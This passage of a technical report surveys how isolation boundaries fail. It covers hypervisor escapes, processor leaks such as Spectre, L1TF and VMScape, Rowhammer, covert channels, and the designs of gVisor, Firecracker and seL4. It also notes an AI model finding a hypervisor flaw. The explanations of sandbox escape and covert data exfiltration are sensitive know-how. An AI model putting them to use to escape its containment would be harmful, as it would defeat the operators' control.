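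Attackers may seldom need an escape, because someone who has stolen an administrator's password can log in to the hypervisor, as ransomware groups often do, and control every guest on it. The intrusion that Huntress stopped only partly fits this explanation. The attackers got in through a VPN and a stolen account, without a rare exploit, but then used the escape anyway. A group that already has a working exploit may find using it quicker than looking for another password.

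Building an exploit that works on somebody else's server is also harder than building one that wins a prize. The toolkit's developers had to prepare for each build of ESXi separately. Wilhelm's flaw was exploitable for only a few months, and two of Kim's escapes work only where the host offers nested virtualization. Researchers can choose a version and configuration that suits their exploit, and they earn money or recognition even if few real systems are vulnerable.

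Defenders have probably also missed some attacks. Many companies run security software inside their guests but little or none on the hypervisor, and a tool that avoids the network and restores its settings leaves few traces. If the dates in the toolkit are right, someone had a way to escape from ESXi at least a year before the flaws became public. One case can't show how many others there are, but it makes the low count of known attacks poor evidence that attacks are rare.

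The low count is an even weaker guide to how many flaws remain. Januscape went unnoticed for 16 years in KVM, the hypervisor that, by Wilhelm's account, almost every large cloud except Microsoft's relied on. Then one researcher published three KVM escapes in one summer. In the notes to Zapscape, Kim said more would follow and advised operators to set up a sustainable process for patching their hypervisors.

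## Processor leaks and memory errors

Even a hypervisor with no bugs would run its guests on shared hardware, which has flaws of its own. Some processors leak data between programs, and some memory chips let one program change another's data.

### How a wrong guess leaks a secret

Fetching data from main memory can take a processor as long as a few hundred simple calculations, so it keeps recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory on the same chip. When a program reaches a decision that depends on data still on its way from memory, the processor predicts the outcome from earlier outcomes and carries on. This is called speculative execution. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results and goes back to the decision, but any data the discarded instructions fetched is still in the cache.

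Spectre, a family of attacks first disclosed in 2018, recovers secrets from those traces. *Rain*, by Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, shows the basic pattern in three lines of code. Suppose the kernel holds a list of 16 numbers and lets programs ask for one by its position. It checks that the position is valid, reads the number and uses it to pick a block in a second table, so that the number 83 leads to block 83. An attacker makes valid requests until the processor expects the check to succeed, then asks for position 5,000, where part of a password is stored. Before the check finishes, the processor reads the byte there, 83, and fetches block 83. The check then fails and the processor discards the results, but block 83 stays in the cache. The attacker times how long each of the 256 possible blocks takes to load, and the fast one reveals the byte.

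Most of the recent attacks use a variant called Spectre v2. Programs often jump to an address that they compute while running, and the processor predicts that address too. An attacker who influences the prediction can make the kernel briefly execute the wrong piece of its own code, which reads a secret and leaves a trace. To prevent this, processors and kernels keep the predictions of different programs separate or clear them when switching between programs.

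### Meltdown and L1TF

Meltdown, also from 2018, was simpler. On affected processors, a program could try to read kernel memory, and instructions using the data could run before the processor had finished checking permission. The program got an error, but those instructions had already left a trace of the data in the cache. Operating system developers responded by removing almost all kernel memory from the page tables used while programs run.

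L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), which researchers discovered in January 2018, lets a guest virtual machine read data outside its boundary. The guest marks an entry in its own page tables as invalid, which should stop the processor from using it. Intel server processors up to the Skylake generation still look up the address in that entry in the L1, the cache closest to the core, and skip the hypervisor's second set of page tables. The guest can then read whatever is in that cache, including another customer's data.

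According to Hertogh and colleagues, the only complete fixes are to replace the processor or to give up the second set of tables, and the latter is very slow. Cloud companies instead empty the L1 cache at certain switches into a guest and never let two customers use one core at the same time. This stops direct leaks between guests. But a core can run two threads at once, so the hypervisor may run on one while the guest runs on the other. Linux developers doubted that anyone could exploit such a short overlap.

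### Leaks from the kernel and between programs

A program that can read all kernel memory can usually read everything in the machine's memory, because a standard Linux kernel maps all physical memory into its own address space. Containers offer little protection against this, since they share the kernel.

Two teams got around Intel's separation of predictions in 2025. Intel processors label each prediction with its privilege level, but only after a slight delay. Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi (2025), in *Branch Privilege Injection*, exploited the delay to give an ordinary program's predictions the kernel's label. Their attack worked on six generations of Intel processors with up-to-date Linux and read about 5,700 bytes a second on the Raptor Cove design.

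The attacks in *Training Solo*, a paper by the Amsterdam research group VUSec, leave the separation intact and use the kernel's own code to train the branch predictor. The group did this through seccomp, the system-call filter that containers rely on, and read memory at 1,700 bytes a second. By exploiting a hardware flaw in several generations of Intel processors, it read kernel memory at up to 17,000 bytes a second and hypervisor memory at 8,500.

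In *TONTOU*, Trujillo and Yan attacked the gap between clearing the predictor and using it. On AMD's Zen 2 processors that gap is two instructions long, and an attacker can time an interrupt (a signal that makes the processor switch to other work) to land inside it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack read 5.47 bytes a second with all of Linux's default Spectre v2 defences on. In five of ten attempts, it found and read the file where Linux stores password hashes, which are scrambled forms of the passwords. The researchers also caused wrong predictions on two Intel processors but did not demonstrate a complete leak there. AMD's engineers have written a fix for Linux, but Intel does not think one is necessary.

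In September 2026 VUSec disclosed another Spectre v2 attack, Branch Target Reuse, which affects Intel, AMD and Arm processors. It targets compilers that produce machine code while a program runs, including those in browsers and the kernel (Kovacs, 2026, *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*). The attack can leak the hash of a Linux administrator's password in minutes, according to *New Spectre Attack Leaks Linux Root Password Hash in Minutes* (Underhill, 2026).

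Newer and less common processors can also leak data. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) describes attacks on two families of processors with the open RISC-V design. On one of them, researchers read kernel memory at 338 bytes a second, and software defences written for other processors cannot be applied directly. AMD had said that its Zen 5 processors were not vulnerable to two leaks disclosed in 2025, but has since said that they are vulnerable to both and to a third. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that Google had by then blocked these leaks between virtual machines and from the host. Programs inside each virtual machine remain exposed until the customer installs a patched kernel and stops and starts the machine.

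Programs can also leak data to each other directly. grsecurity's *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* describes an attack on real software and points out that almost no program except Chrome requests clearing of the branch predictor. Such requests would not have helped at the time, because the clearing had a fault that Intel later fixed.

Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs scripts from many customers, had even less separation between them. The Hacker News' *Side-Channel Attack* summarises a 2026 experiment in which one script read a login token from another on Cloudflare's production system. Both scripts belonged to the researchers. The token leaked at up to 12 bits a second, 360 times as fast as in an attack from 2021. Cloudflare has since improved the system that moves suspicious scripts into separate processes, and added V8's heap sandbox and a hardware restriction on memory access.

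### Leaks out of virtual machines

VMScape, an attack that a team at ETH Zurich published in September 2025, lets a guest read the memory of the QEMU process that simulates its devices. According to *VMSCAPE* in the Linux kernel documentation, Linux applied its Spectre v2 protection for ordinary programs when the processor switched from one program to another. But QEMU could run after a VM exit without such a switch, and it then used branch predictions that the guest had trained.

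The abstract of an ETH Zurich paper, reproduced in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*, describes an attack that leaked 32 bytes a second on an AMD Zen 4 host with unmodified QEMU. The weakness affects all five generations of AMD's Zen processors and some Intel processors. According to SC Media, the researchers read 98.7 percent of bytes correctly, but the attack succeeded only 43 percent of the time.

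Since each virtual machine has its own QEMU process, VMScape mainly exposes data the host holds for the attacker's own machine, such as its disk encryption key. That is less serious than reading another virtual machine's memory, although an ordinary program in the guest could use QEMU to attack the guest's kernel.

Hertogh and colleagues read a neighbouring virtual machine's memory with an attack called L1TF Reloaded. It combines L1TF with hypervisor code that checks a position in a list and then reads the entry. This code brings a secret of the attacker's choosing into the L1 cache, and the guest can then use L1TF to read it from the core's other thread. The code is harmless by itself because it lacks the second step of a Spectre leak, which leaves a trace of the secret's value.

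The researchers rented machines on Google's cloud as ordinary customers, with the company's permission, and put their own victim virtual machine on the same host. In 25 of 28 runs they stole the private key of a web server running in it. The successful runs took 14.2 hours on average, but the first step alone could take from half an hour to three days. Ten further runs on a host full of busy virtual machines all succeeded and took about as long.

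The same attack on Amazon's cloud leaked only non-sensitive data from the host. Amazon's hypervisor leaves its guests' memory out of its own page tables, so an attacker can't make it load that memory. Google paid more than $150,000 for the report, the largest reward its cloud bounty programme had given, and has since added a similar defence on the affected processors.

The attack works only if the attacker has a virtual machine on the same host as the victim and the host's processor design dates from 2018 or earlier. A contest would not reveal these requirements. Customers normally can't choose who shares their host, so the attack is much easier for someone who doesn't care whose key they steal.

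Hosts can also attack guests. AMD's SEV-SNP is meant to hide a virtual machine's memory even from the company running the server. The Hacker News reports that two attacks published in November 2026, Mior and Skyfall, let a malicious host read that memory. These attacks matter to customers who distrust their cloud provider, but they don't help an attacker confined to a guest.

### Which secrets a slow leak threatens

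At VMScape's 32 bytes a second, reading 4 kilobytes (4,096 bytes) takes 128 seconds. A terabyte, which is roughly the size of an AI model with 500 billion parameters at two bytes each, would take 990 years. The other published rates give the following times:

| Attack | What it reads | Bytes per second | Time for 4 kilobytes | Time for a terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training Solo | Kernel, from a program | 17,000 | 0.2 seconds | 1.9 years |
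| Training Solo | Hypervisor, from a guest | 8,500 | 0.5 seconds | 3.7 years |
| Branch Privilege Injection | Kernel, from a program | 5,700 | 0.7 seconds | 5.5 years |
| Spectre on RISC-V | Kernel, from a program | 338 | 12 seconds | 94 years |
| VMScape | QEMU, from a guest | 32 | 2 minutes | 990 years |
| Interrupt injection | Kernel, from a program | 5.47 | 12 minutes | 5,800 years |
| Cloudflare Workers | One customer's script, from another's | 1.5 | 46 minutes | 21,000 years |
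| L1TF Reloaded | One guest, from another | About 1 | 68 minutes | 32,000 years |

These attacks therefore threaten passwords, login tokens and cryptographic keys far more than databases or AI models. But an attacker can use these small secrets to get the larger data. With a disk's encryption key and a copy of the encrypted disk, they can read all of it, and with an administrator's password, they can log in and download the files.

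An attack also takes longer than the reading time suggests, because the attacker first has to find the secret. SecurityWeek quotes the VMScape researchers as saying they needed 1,092 seconds to find and extract a disk-encryption key. In L1TF Reloaded, reading the key took 0.4 of the attack's 14.2 hours. Replacing keys every hour would defeat most runs of such an attack, but an attacker who starts over with each new key could still get lucky and extract one before it is replaced.

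It is unsafe to assume that leaks will stay slow. At 8,500 bytes a second, a guest could copy a gigabyte of hypervisor memory in about 33 hours.

### What the fixes cost

Linux now fixes VMScape by clearing the predictor after a guest runs and before QEMU runs. If QEMU has nothing to do, Linux skips the clearing, so the slowdown depends on how often the guest uses simulated devices. According to the abstract that Semiconductor Engineering reproduces, this kind of selective clearing has very little effect on speed in common situations.

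Fixing L1TF completely on old processors slows them down much more. To stop leaks from the host, an operator can either give up the second set of page tables or empty the L1 cache at every switch into a guest and turn off the second thread on each core. Pausing the second thread whenever the hypervisor runs has much the same effect as turning it off, but is also slow. Hertogh and colleagues found neither of these thread restrictions on Google's or Amazon's machines.

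Hertogh and colleagues argue that their attack worked because companies make each known attack impractical without removing the fault behind it. An attacker can then combine two faults that seemed harmless on their own. Removing the dangerous code is not a dependable alternative either. Google tried to remove every such piece of code from KVM in 2020, but Hertogh and colleagues found a usable one after a few hours of reading.

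Amazon's approach of making guest memory inaccessible to the hypervisor adds little overhead and also protects against leaks that nobody has found yet. But leaks can still expose the hypervisor's own data, which an attacker could use to find targets in memory for a separate attack that corrupts the host.

### Rowhammer

Unlike processor leaks, which let an attacker read data, Rowhammer lets an attacker change it. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Reading a row slightly disturbs the charge in the rows next to it. The computer refreshes every row many times a second, but a program that reads the same rows often enough between refreshes can flip a nearby bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The program needs permission only to read its own memory, but the bit it flips may be in someone else's.

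A single flipped bit can be enough to take over a machine if it is in a page table. Suppose an entry lets a program write to page 1,024 of physical memory. Flipping one binary digit of that number changes it to 1,028. If page 1,028 holds one of the program's page tables, the program can write its own entries there and give itself access to any memory, including the kernel's.

The 2016 attack Flip Feng Shui crossed between virtual machines in this way without touching a page table. It relied on a feature that saves memory by storing identical pages from different guests only once. The attackers used this feature to get a victim's data onto a weak spot in the chip, then flipped a bit in a key that controlled who could log in, which made the key weak enough to break. Operators can prevent this version by turning the feature off.

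Manufacturers added defences to later chips, but researchers have kept getting past them. In September 2025 a team from ETH Zurich and Google published Phoenix, a Rowhammer attack that flips bits in DDR5, the current standard for main memory. The team used it to gain root access on a desktop computer. Servers usually have error-correcting memory, which makes Rowhammer harder by repairing single flips, but several flips close together can defeat the error correction.

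Graphics cards have the same problem. GPUHammer, a 2025 attack from the University of Toronto, flipped bits in the memory of an NVIDIA card and showed that one flip could ruin the accuracy of an AI model. In 2026, researchers corrupted the page tables of NVIDIA cards and used this to take control of the host. Anyone who rents out shares of a graphics card therefore depends on its memory as well as its driver for isolation.

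### Covert channels

In all these attacks the victim is unwilling, but in a covert channel two isolated programs cooperate to pass data that neither has permission to send. One program keeps a shared part of the processor busy to send a 1 and leaves it idle to send a 0. The other repeatedly times a fixed set of instructions, which take longer when that part is busy.

Hertogh and colleagues used the same kind of slowdown to tell whether their two threads were on the same core. In 2020, researchers demonstrated a channel between programs on different cores that also needed no shared memory.

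A covert channel is easier to build than a leak, because the sender already has the secret and can repeat any bit that gets lost. It is also harder to close. Patches for Spectre stop a program from giving away data by accident, but they don't stop programs from competing for the same hardware. Even the proofs of correctness for the small kernel seL4 don't cover timing. Operators can slow a channel down by adding noise, but to remove it they have to stop the two programs from sharing hardware.

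When a sandbox has no network access, data can get out this way only if a cooperating program on the same hardware has a network connection.

### Whether anyone has used these attacks

None of the disclosures from 2025 and 2026 includes a confirmed attack on a real victim. Cloudflare found no sign of such an attack in the previous three years. Intel has seen no complete interrupt-injection attack on its processors outside the laboratory, and neither Google nor AMD reported any use of the three Zen 5 leaks.

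This is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Hertogh and colleagues developed and ran their attack on Google's and Amazon's production machines over several months, and both companies told them that no monitoring system had detected it, although Google had been running a system to detect certain L1TF attacks since 2018. A Spectre-type leak doesn't cause a crash or break any rule that the operating system could log, and a stolen key works just like a legitimate one.

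Detectors can look for unusual patterns in the processor's counters, such as those that track wrong predictions and cache misses. Hardware, other programs and the attacker's pacing all distort these readings, so *Characterizing the Variance Envelope*, a 2026 study of Spectre's traces, tested three attacks on four processor designs.

Such attacks are still probably rare, because they need the right processor, often code running on the right host, and considerable work for each target. An attacker who can already run code on a shared machine will often do better with an ordinary kernel flaw, which gives full control within seconds.

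## Designs that expose as little code as possible

Operators can do little about processor flaws, but they can choose how much software an attacker can reach. A container exposes most of the Linux kernel, and a conventional hypervisor exposes dozens of simulated devices. Three well-known designs expose much less. Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between programs and the host's kernel, Amazon's Firecracker runs virtual machines with only a few devices, and seL4 is a kernel small enough that researchers have proved it correct.

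### gVisor

gVisor runs ordinary containers but intercepts their system calls. It passes each call to the Sentry, a kernel that runs as an unprivileged process and keeps its own records of the container's processes, memory and open files. If a program asks which process started it, for example, the Sentry looks up the answer in those records. It makes a system call to the host only when it needs something from outside, such as more memory.

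A separate process, the Gofer, opens files for the Sentry, so an attacker who takes over the Sentry still cannot read or write the host's files directly. gVisor also has its own network code, because the Linux kernel's version shares much more state between containers (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020, *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*).

gVisor is not small. It runs to hundreds of thousands of lines of Go, a language that prevents most memory errors. The Sentry handled 237 of Linux's roughly 350 system calls in late 2019, and 260 by the January 2021 version that *G-Fuzz* (2024) describes. An attacker inside the container can try to exploit any of that code.

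The advantage of gVisor is that a successful attack on this code gains the attacker much less. In an ordinary container, a flaw in the handling of a system call can give the attacker control of the host's kernel. In gVisor, it gives them control of an unprivileged process, and a seccomp filter limits which system calls that process can make to the host. Anjali and colleagues counted 53 permitted calls, or 68 if the operator lets gVisor use the host's network code. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026), which compares five products for running untrusted code, counted 84.

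Williams, Koller and Lum (2018) argue in *Say Goodbye to Virtualization for a Safer Cloud* that virtual machines isolate well because their interface to the host is low-level, which leaves less kernel code to trust. They add that moving parts of the kernel into ordinary processes can give any program such an interface without virtualization.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov discuss three recent Linux flaws that support the argument: two use-after-free flaws in the code for communication between guests and hosts, and one flaw in the kernel's cryptographic interface, evidently Copy Fail. All three threaten ordinary containers directly, but they largely do not affect gVisor because the Sentry does not forward the requests that would trigger them.

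gVisor does not separate everything. According to *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026), a paper on leaks through the page cache, it does not necessarily make private copies of files stored on the host. Containers can therefore still share the kernel's cached copies. Andronchik and Lokhmakov also found that a program inside gVisor could read the host's total memory and the product name of its hardware. Neither fact opens a way out, but the product name can reveal which cloud company owns the machine.

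Between May 2024 and May 2026, gVisor had three published flaws. Two leaked information about the host, and the third let an attacker gain privileges only inside the sandbox. gVisor's only published escape dates from 2018, when a gap in the seccomp filter let code in the sandbox rename files on the host.

More flaws certainly exist in code based on gVisor. *G-Fuzz* describes a fuzzer (a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for failures) directed at chosen parts of gVisor. The fuzzer found multiple vulnerabilities in a modified version of gVisor that a company was using.

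### Firecracker

Firecracker does the job that QEMU does in a conventional set-up. KVM still runs the guest on the processor, while Firecracker simulates the rest of the machine. Amazon designed it to run short pieces of customers' code, which need little more than a disk and a network connection.

Firecracker simulates seven devices, while QEMU simulates more than 40 (van Rijn and Rellermeyer, *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms*, 2021). Firecracker has no floppy disk controller, for example, so a flaw like VENOM could not occur in it. *Firecracker* (2020), a summary of Amazon's paper on the design, gives the program's length as about 50,000 lines of Rust. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) give 85,000. The sources may count differently, but the program has probably grown a good deal.

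Each microVM has its own Firecracker process. A companion program called the jailer sets up namespaces and control groups, gives up its administrator rights and only then starts Firecracker. A seccomp filter also limits which system calls Firecracker can make. In 2020 the filter allowed 36, and Firecracker could also check the values a program passed with them. By 2026 the filter allowed 55.

An attacker in a Firecracker guest who targets the host through the simulated devices therefore has to exploit one of a few devices and then escape from a tightly restricted process. The jailer and the filter do not help against a flaw in KVM itself, because KVM runs in the host's kernel. Firecracker on ARM processors was presumably exposed to a KVM flaw such as ITScape, which did not require nested virtualization.

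Three of Firecracker's published flaws concern the boundary with the host:

| Flaw | Where it was | What an attacker needs | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2019-18960 | The device that carries data between guest and host | Control of the guest | A crash, or possibly code running in the Firecracker process |
| CVE-2026-1386 | The jailer | Access to the jailer's folder on the host | The ability to overwrite files on the host |
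| CVE-2026-5747 | An optional interface for simulated devices | Administrator rights in the guest | A crash or, under further conditions, code running on the host |

The jailer flaw involved a symbolic link, like several of the flaws in runc. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, explains that Amazon's own services were safe because they restrict access to the host and to the jailer's folder. Andronchik and Lokhmakov count the flaw as an escape, but someone confined to a microVM would first need access to that folder, so the flaw alone was not a way out of the virtual machine.

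CVE-2026-5747, an out-of-bounds write, was more serious. A guest could change the settings of a device's request queue after the device had started, when Firecracker no longer expected them to change. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), an attacker could crash Firecracker this way, but running code on the host also required something like a custom guest kernel or a particular way of restoring the machine from a snapshot. The affected interface was off by default, and no AWS service was affected. Other operators may have been exposed, since some turn the interface on for speed and some let customers supply their own kernels.

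### Why Rust does not rule out memory errors

Rust's compiler normally rejects code that could write outside the space set aside for it or use memory after freeing it. These checks require information about where each piece of data is and which parts of the program can use it. A hypervisor handles memory for which the compiler has no such information. To send a packet, for example, a guest gives the hypervisor a number giving the packet's location in guest memory. The hypervisor has to turn that number into a real address and read from it.

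Rust lets code read or write through a raw memory address only in sections marked "unsafe", where the programmer takes over some of the compiler's checks. If the programmer forgets to check that a whole packet lies inside the guest's memory, or checks a value that the guest can later change, the result can be the same kind of memory corruption as in C. The marking still helps, because reviewers know which sections need the most attention.

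In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported a flaw of this kind in a hypervisor written in a memory-safe language. Its AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a mistake in one of the unsafe operations that could let a hostile guest write out of bounds in the memory of a process on the host (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*). Carlini and colleagues think an attacker could easily use the flaw to crash the host and could conceivably use it as part of an exploit chain. Mythos Preview tried to write a working exploit and failed.

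That failure is some evidence that this flaw was hard to exploit, because the same model wrote a browser exploit that used four flaws and escaped both the renderer's sandbox and the operating system's. It is weak evidence about what a later model or a patient human expert could do with it.

Carlini and colleagues did not name the hypervisor because its developers had not yet fixed the flaw. They promised to reveal the details after disclosure, but had not added the name to their article as of July. A list of disclosed flaws from Anthropic (2026), updated on 2 November, includes CVE-2026-5747 in Firecracker, which AWS credits Anthropic with reporting. Neither company says whether this is the flaw in the unnamed hypervisor. The dates also leave this unclear, because AWS announced its fix for Firecracker on the same day that the article described the hypervisor flaw as unpatched.

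Another hypervisor written in Rust, Cloud Hypervisor, had a use-after-free in its simulated disk in May 2026. According to its security advisory, an attacker could develop the flaw into a full escape. Memory-safe languages greatly reduce the amount of code in which such mistakes can occur, but some of the remaining code handles requests from guests.

### How much of the host's kernel is still in use

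gVisor and Firecracker both depend on the Linux kernel underneath, and two studies have measured how much of it they use. Anjali and colleagues ran four workloads on each system, one each for the processor, the network, memory and writing files. A tool recorded every line of kernel code that ran at least once, out of 806,318 lines in total.

| System | System calls allowed to the host | Lines of host kernel code that ran | Share of the kernel |
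|---|---|---|---|
| Linux without isolation | All (about 350) | 63,163 | 7.8% |
| Firecracker | 36 | 77,392 | 9.6% |
| Container | All except 44 | 90,595 | 11.2% |
| gVisor | 53 | 91,161 | 11.3% |

gVisor used slightly more of the kernel than an ordinary container did, even though its purpose is to keep programs away from the kernel. Firecracker used 23 percent more than programs with no isolation at all. Much of the extra code was not in separate functions but in branches of functions that ordinary programs also use. gVisor did call some of the code much less often, because it handles most memory mapping itself.

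Van Rijn and Rellermeyer recorded which kernel functions ran and gave more weight to those that attackers were more likely to exploit. By this measure, Firecracker and gVisor exposed some of the most code, although both are meant to expose the least. Firecracker called into the host's kernel more than any other system they tested, including QEMU, and gVisor also scored worse than ordinary containers.

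But both studies measured well-behaved programs rather than attacks. A program in a container can make around 300 system calls, including obscure ones that no benchmark uses, with whatever arguments it chooses. With Firecracker or gVisor, the kernel mostly handles requests from Firecracker or the Sentry. An attacker can influence those requests but cannot write them directly without first taking over the process that makes them. Van Rijn and Rellermeyer acknowledge that their measure does not account for such layers of defence.

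The measurements are more useful for judging the second step of an attack, after the attacker has taken over Firecracker or the Sentry. Even a short list of permitted system calls can still lead to tens of thousands of lines of kernel code, so allowing 36 calls instead of 360 does not necessarily cut the reachable code to a tenth.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov came closer to measuring what an attacker could reach. They took 14 features that have played a part in past kernel exploits or container escapes and tested whether code inside each sandbox could use them. It could use five in gVisor, seven in a Firecracker product and eleven in a product based on ordinary containers. The figures for Firecracker and containers are not really comparable, because code in a Firecracker microVM mostly reaches the guest's own kernel, whereas all eleven features in the container product reach the host's kernel.

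### seL4 and what its proofs cover

seL4 takes the reduction much further. It is a microkernel, which means that it does only the few things that need full control of the processor, such as dividing up memory, switching between programs and passing messages. File systems, network code and most device drivers run as ordinary processes. A program can use only the objects for which it holds a capability, an unforgeable permission that the kernel keeps track of, much as in the object-capability languages.

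The version of the seL4 kernel that Gerwin Klein and colleagues verified in 2009 had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language. That was small enough for a team to prove things about every line, although it took many years of work. The Linux kernel that Anjali and colleagues measured was more than 80 times as large.

The proof starts from a specification, a mathematical description of what each system call should do. For example, a request to use a page of memory might succeed if the program holds the right capability, and otherwise return an error and change nothing. The proof shows that the C code does only what the specification allows, whatever system calls a program makes and in any order. A program called Isabelle checks every step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the researchers' reasoning.

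A proof that the kernel does only what its specification allows rules out whole classes of flaws. For example, the proof would fail if the kernel could copy a 300-byte name into a 256-byte space, because the specification does not allow that. While working on the proof, the team found more than a hundred bugs that testing had missed.

Researchers later proved two properties that matter directly for isolation. Integrity means a program cannot change data without permission to write to it, and confidentiality means it cannot learn data without permission to read it. Both hold only if the system's designer assigned the capabilities correctly. For some processors, researchers have also proved that the machine code matches the C code, so those versions do not depend on the compiler being correct.

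The proofs rest on assumptions about everything they do not cover:

- **The hardware works as described.** A Rowhammer attack would break this assumption.
- **The boot code sets the system up correctly.** The original proof begins only after the kernel has started, and it also takes the assembly code on trust.
- **Devices do not write to memory they should not touch.** A network card can put data in memory without going through the processor's permission checks, so a hostile driver could tell it to overwrite the kernel. The designer has to trust such drivers or use hardware that restricts the device.

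seL4's proof of confidentiality does not cover timing channels, and its proofs apply only to particular processors and configurations. Developers have fixed bugs in versions of seL4 that the proofs did not cover, including some versions that run virtual machines. Such bugs do not contradict the proofs, but operators who use those versions do not get the full guarantee. Proofs also have to be kept up to date as code changes, as the critical flaw in Cranelift, the compiler used by Wasmtime, illustrates.

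### The HACMS helicopter and quadcopter

The best-known practical test of seL4 came from HACMS, a programme that DARPA, the US military research agency, began in 2012. Its engineers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter made by Boeing. DARPA then had professional attackers try to take over both aircraft.

The attackers had the quadcopter's source code but could not find a way to take control of it. The engineers had also rewritten much of the flight software in a language designed to rule out memory errors, so this result is not mainly evidence about seL4.

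The helicopter tested isolation more directly. Quanta Magazine's *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016) reports that attackers could easily have taken over the original system. In the summer of 2015, they had six weeks with the rebuilt version, starting with access to one part of its computer system. They tried to reach the flight controls from there, but they could only disrupt that part, not get out of it.

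This test was much harder than most because the attackers started inside. They had weeks and unusually good access, whereas a failed attempt at Pwn2Own may mean only that ten minutes ran out. Still, this was one team attacking one system. If the proofs' assumptions held, the attackers could not exploit the kernel's code, so the test mainly checked whether the engineers had set up the rest of the system properly.

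Isolating programs was also easier on the helicopter than on a cloud server, because the helicopter's engineers knew in advance which programs would run and which needed to communicate. A sandbox for arbitrary software usually has to support Linux programs. seL4 can run Linux in a virtual machine, but that requires more code to simulate devices, and the kernel's proofs do not cover that code.

### What a short list of flaws shows

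Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared the published flaws in five isolation engines over the two years to May 2026. The list was short for all of them:

| Engine | Type | Published flaws | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| runc | Container | 4 | 310,000 |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 3 | Not given |
| Firecracker | MicroVM | 2 | 85,000 |
| Cloud Hypervisor | MicroVM | 2 | Not given |
| libkrun | MicroVM | 0 | 72,000 |

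The zero for libkrun is the least informative figure in the table. Its developers don't fuzz it, and it has far fewer followers than Firecracker. Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to rank it because the most likely explanation for the zero is that nobody has looked hard enough. gVisor's record deserves more weight because its developers test it continuously with a public fuzzer.

Comparing flaws per line of code is also misleading. By that measure runc looks better than Firecracker, with about 1.3 published flaws per 100,000 lines against about 2.4. But these rates are based on very few flaws, and runc's count leaves out the Linux kernel, which provides most of a container's isolation, while Firecracker's leaves out KVM. The kernel had about 3,500 published flaws in the same two years. Its developers assign CVEs very freely, so most of those would not help an attacker escape, but Copy Fail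 and Dirty Frag show that some do.

Too few people have probably looked for flaws in the smaller designs. Nobody attempted Firecracker at Pwn2Own in Berlin, even though Amazon had made a larger reward possible. Two of the three microVM engines in the comparison had serious flaws published within about four months in 2026, after years with few or none. This was probably because of more searching, some of it by AI models, since the code did not suddenly get worse.

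The case for these designs is stronger when it rests on what an attacker can reach than on how few flaws have been published. Firecracker has no floppy controller, and the Sentry keeps most system calls away from the host, however little anyone has studied or attacked them. seL4's proofs go further because they cover flaws that nobody has thought to look for. A short list of published flaws adds little without a record of how hard people searched. Anthropic's list gives the flaw that Claude found in Firecracker but not how much of the code the model examined.

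## Misconfiguration and stolen access

Even seL4's proofs assume that the system's designer assigned permissions correctly. A misconfiguration is a setting or granted permission that opens a boundary without any flaw in the isolation software. Many security specialists think isolation fails this way, or through stolen passwords, far more often than through new exploits. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual review from Google's incident-response company, attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. The known attacks mostly support this view, but they provide little evidence about how strong a correctly configured boundary is.

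### Settings that open a container

The broadest of these settings is "privileged" mode, which gives a container's programs every capability and access to the host's devices. Docker also turns off the seccomp filter in this mode. A process that can open the host's disk as a device can read and change any file on it, and the kernel allows this because the operator chose the setting.

Other settings keep the container restricted but let it influence something unrestricted outside it. Docker's engine, which starts and stops containers, runs as root on the host and takes requests through a socket, a kind of file that other programs can write to. Operators sometimes make the socket available inside a container so that a build or monitoring tool there can manage other containers. Any program that can write to the socket can also request a new privileged container, so it effectively has root on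 the host. If the operator opens the engine to the network without requiring a login, anyone who can connect has the same power.

Letting a container write to a host folder is dangerous if the host later runs or trusts the files in it. For example, an attacker who can write to the host's folder of scheduled tasks can take control of the whole machine.

Kubernetes, which runs containers across a group of machines called a cluster, adds accounts for programs. It starts containers in small groups called pods and by default gives each pod a token for one of these accounts. If the account is allowed to create any kind of pod, an attacker who reads the token can create a privileged one.

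Cloud machines also have a metadata service, an internal address that supplies facts about the machine and often temporary credentials for other cloud services. An attacker in a container that can reach this address may get credentials meant for the whole machine. The attacker can then read the company's stored files without exploiting the host's kernel.

In all these cases the isolation software works as configured, so patching it won't help. A stronger boundary helps with only some of them. If a privileged container runs inside its own virtual machine, the attacker gets the virtual machine's devices, not the host's. But a stolen token or cloud credential is just as useful to an attacker inside a virtual machine.

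### Cryptomining through open container engines

Cryptomining gangs have attacked open Docker engines for years. They use other people's processors to earn cryptocurrency, so almost any server suits them. Trend Micro's *Coinminer, DDoS Bot Attack Docker Daemon Ports* lists traces that include a web domain named after the group TeamTNT and a script named after Kinsing, another mining operation.

Later campaigns also stole credentials. Datadog Security Labs' *An analysis of a TeamTNT doppelgänger* (2024) describes attackers who scanned the internet for exposed Docker engines, installed backdoors and collected cloud credentials. They then tried to use those credentials to create new accounts, which would have let them keep their access even after the owner closed the engine. Red Sky Alliance reports that researchers at Aqua also caught TeamTNT itself spreading a worm and mining software through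 exposed engines.

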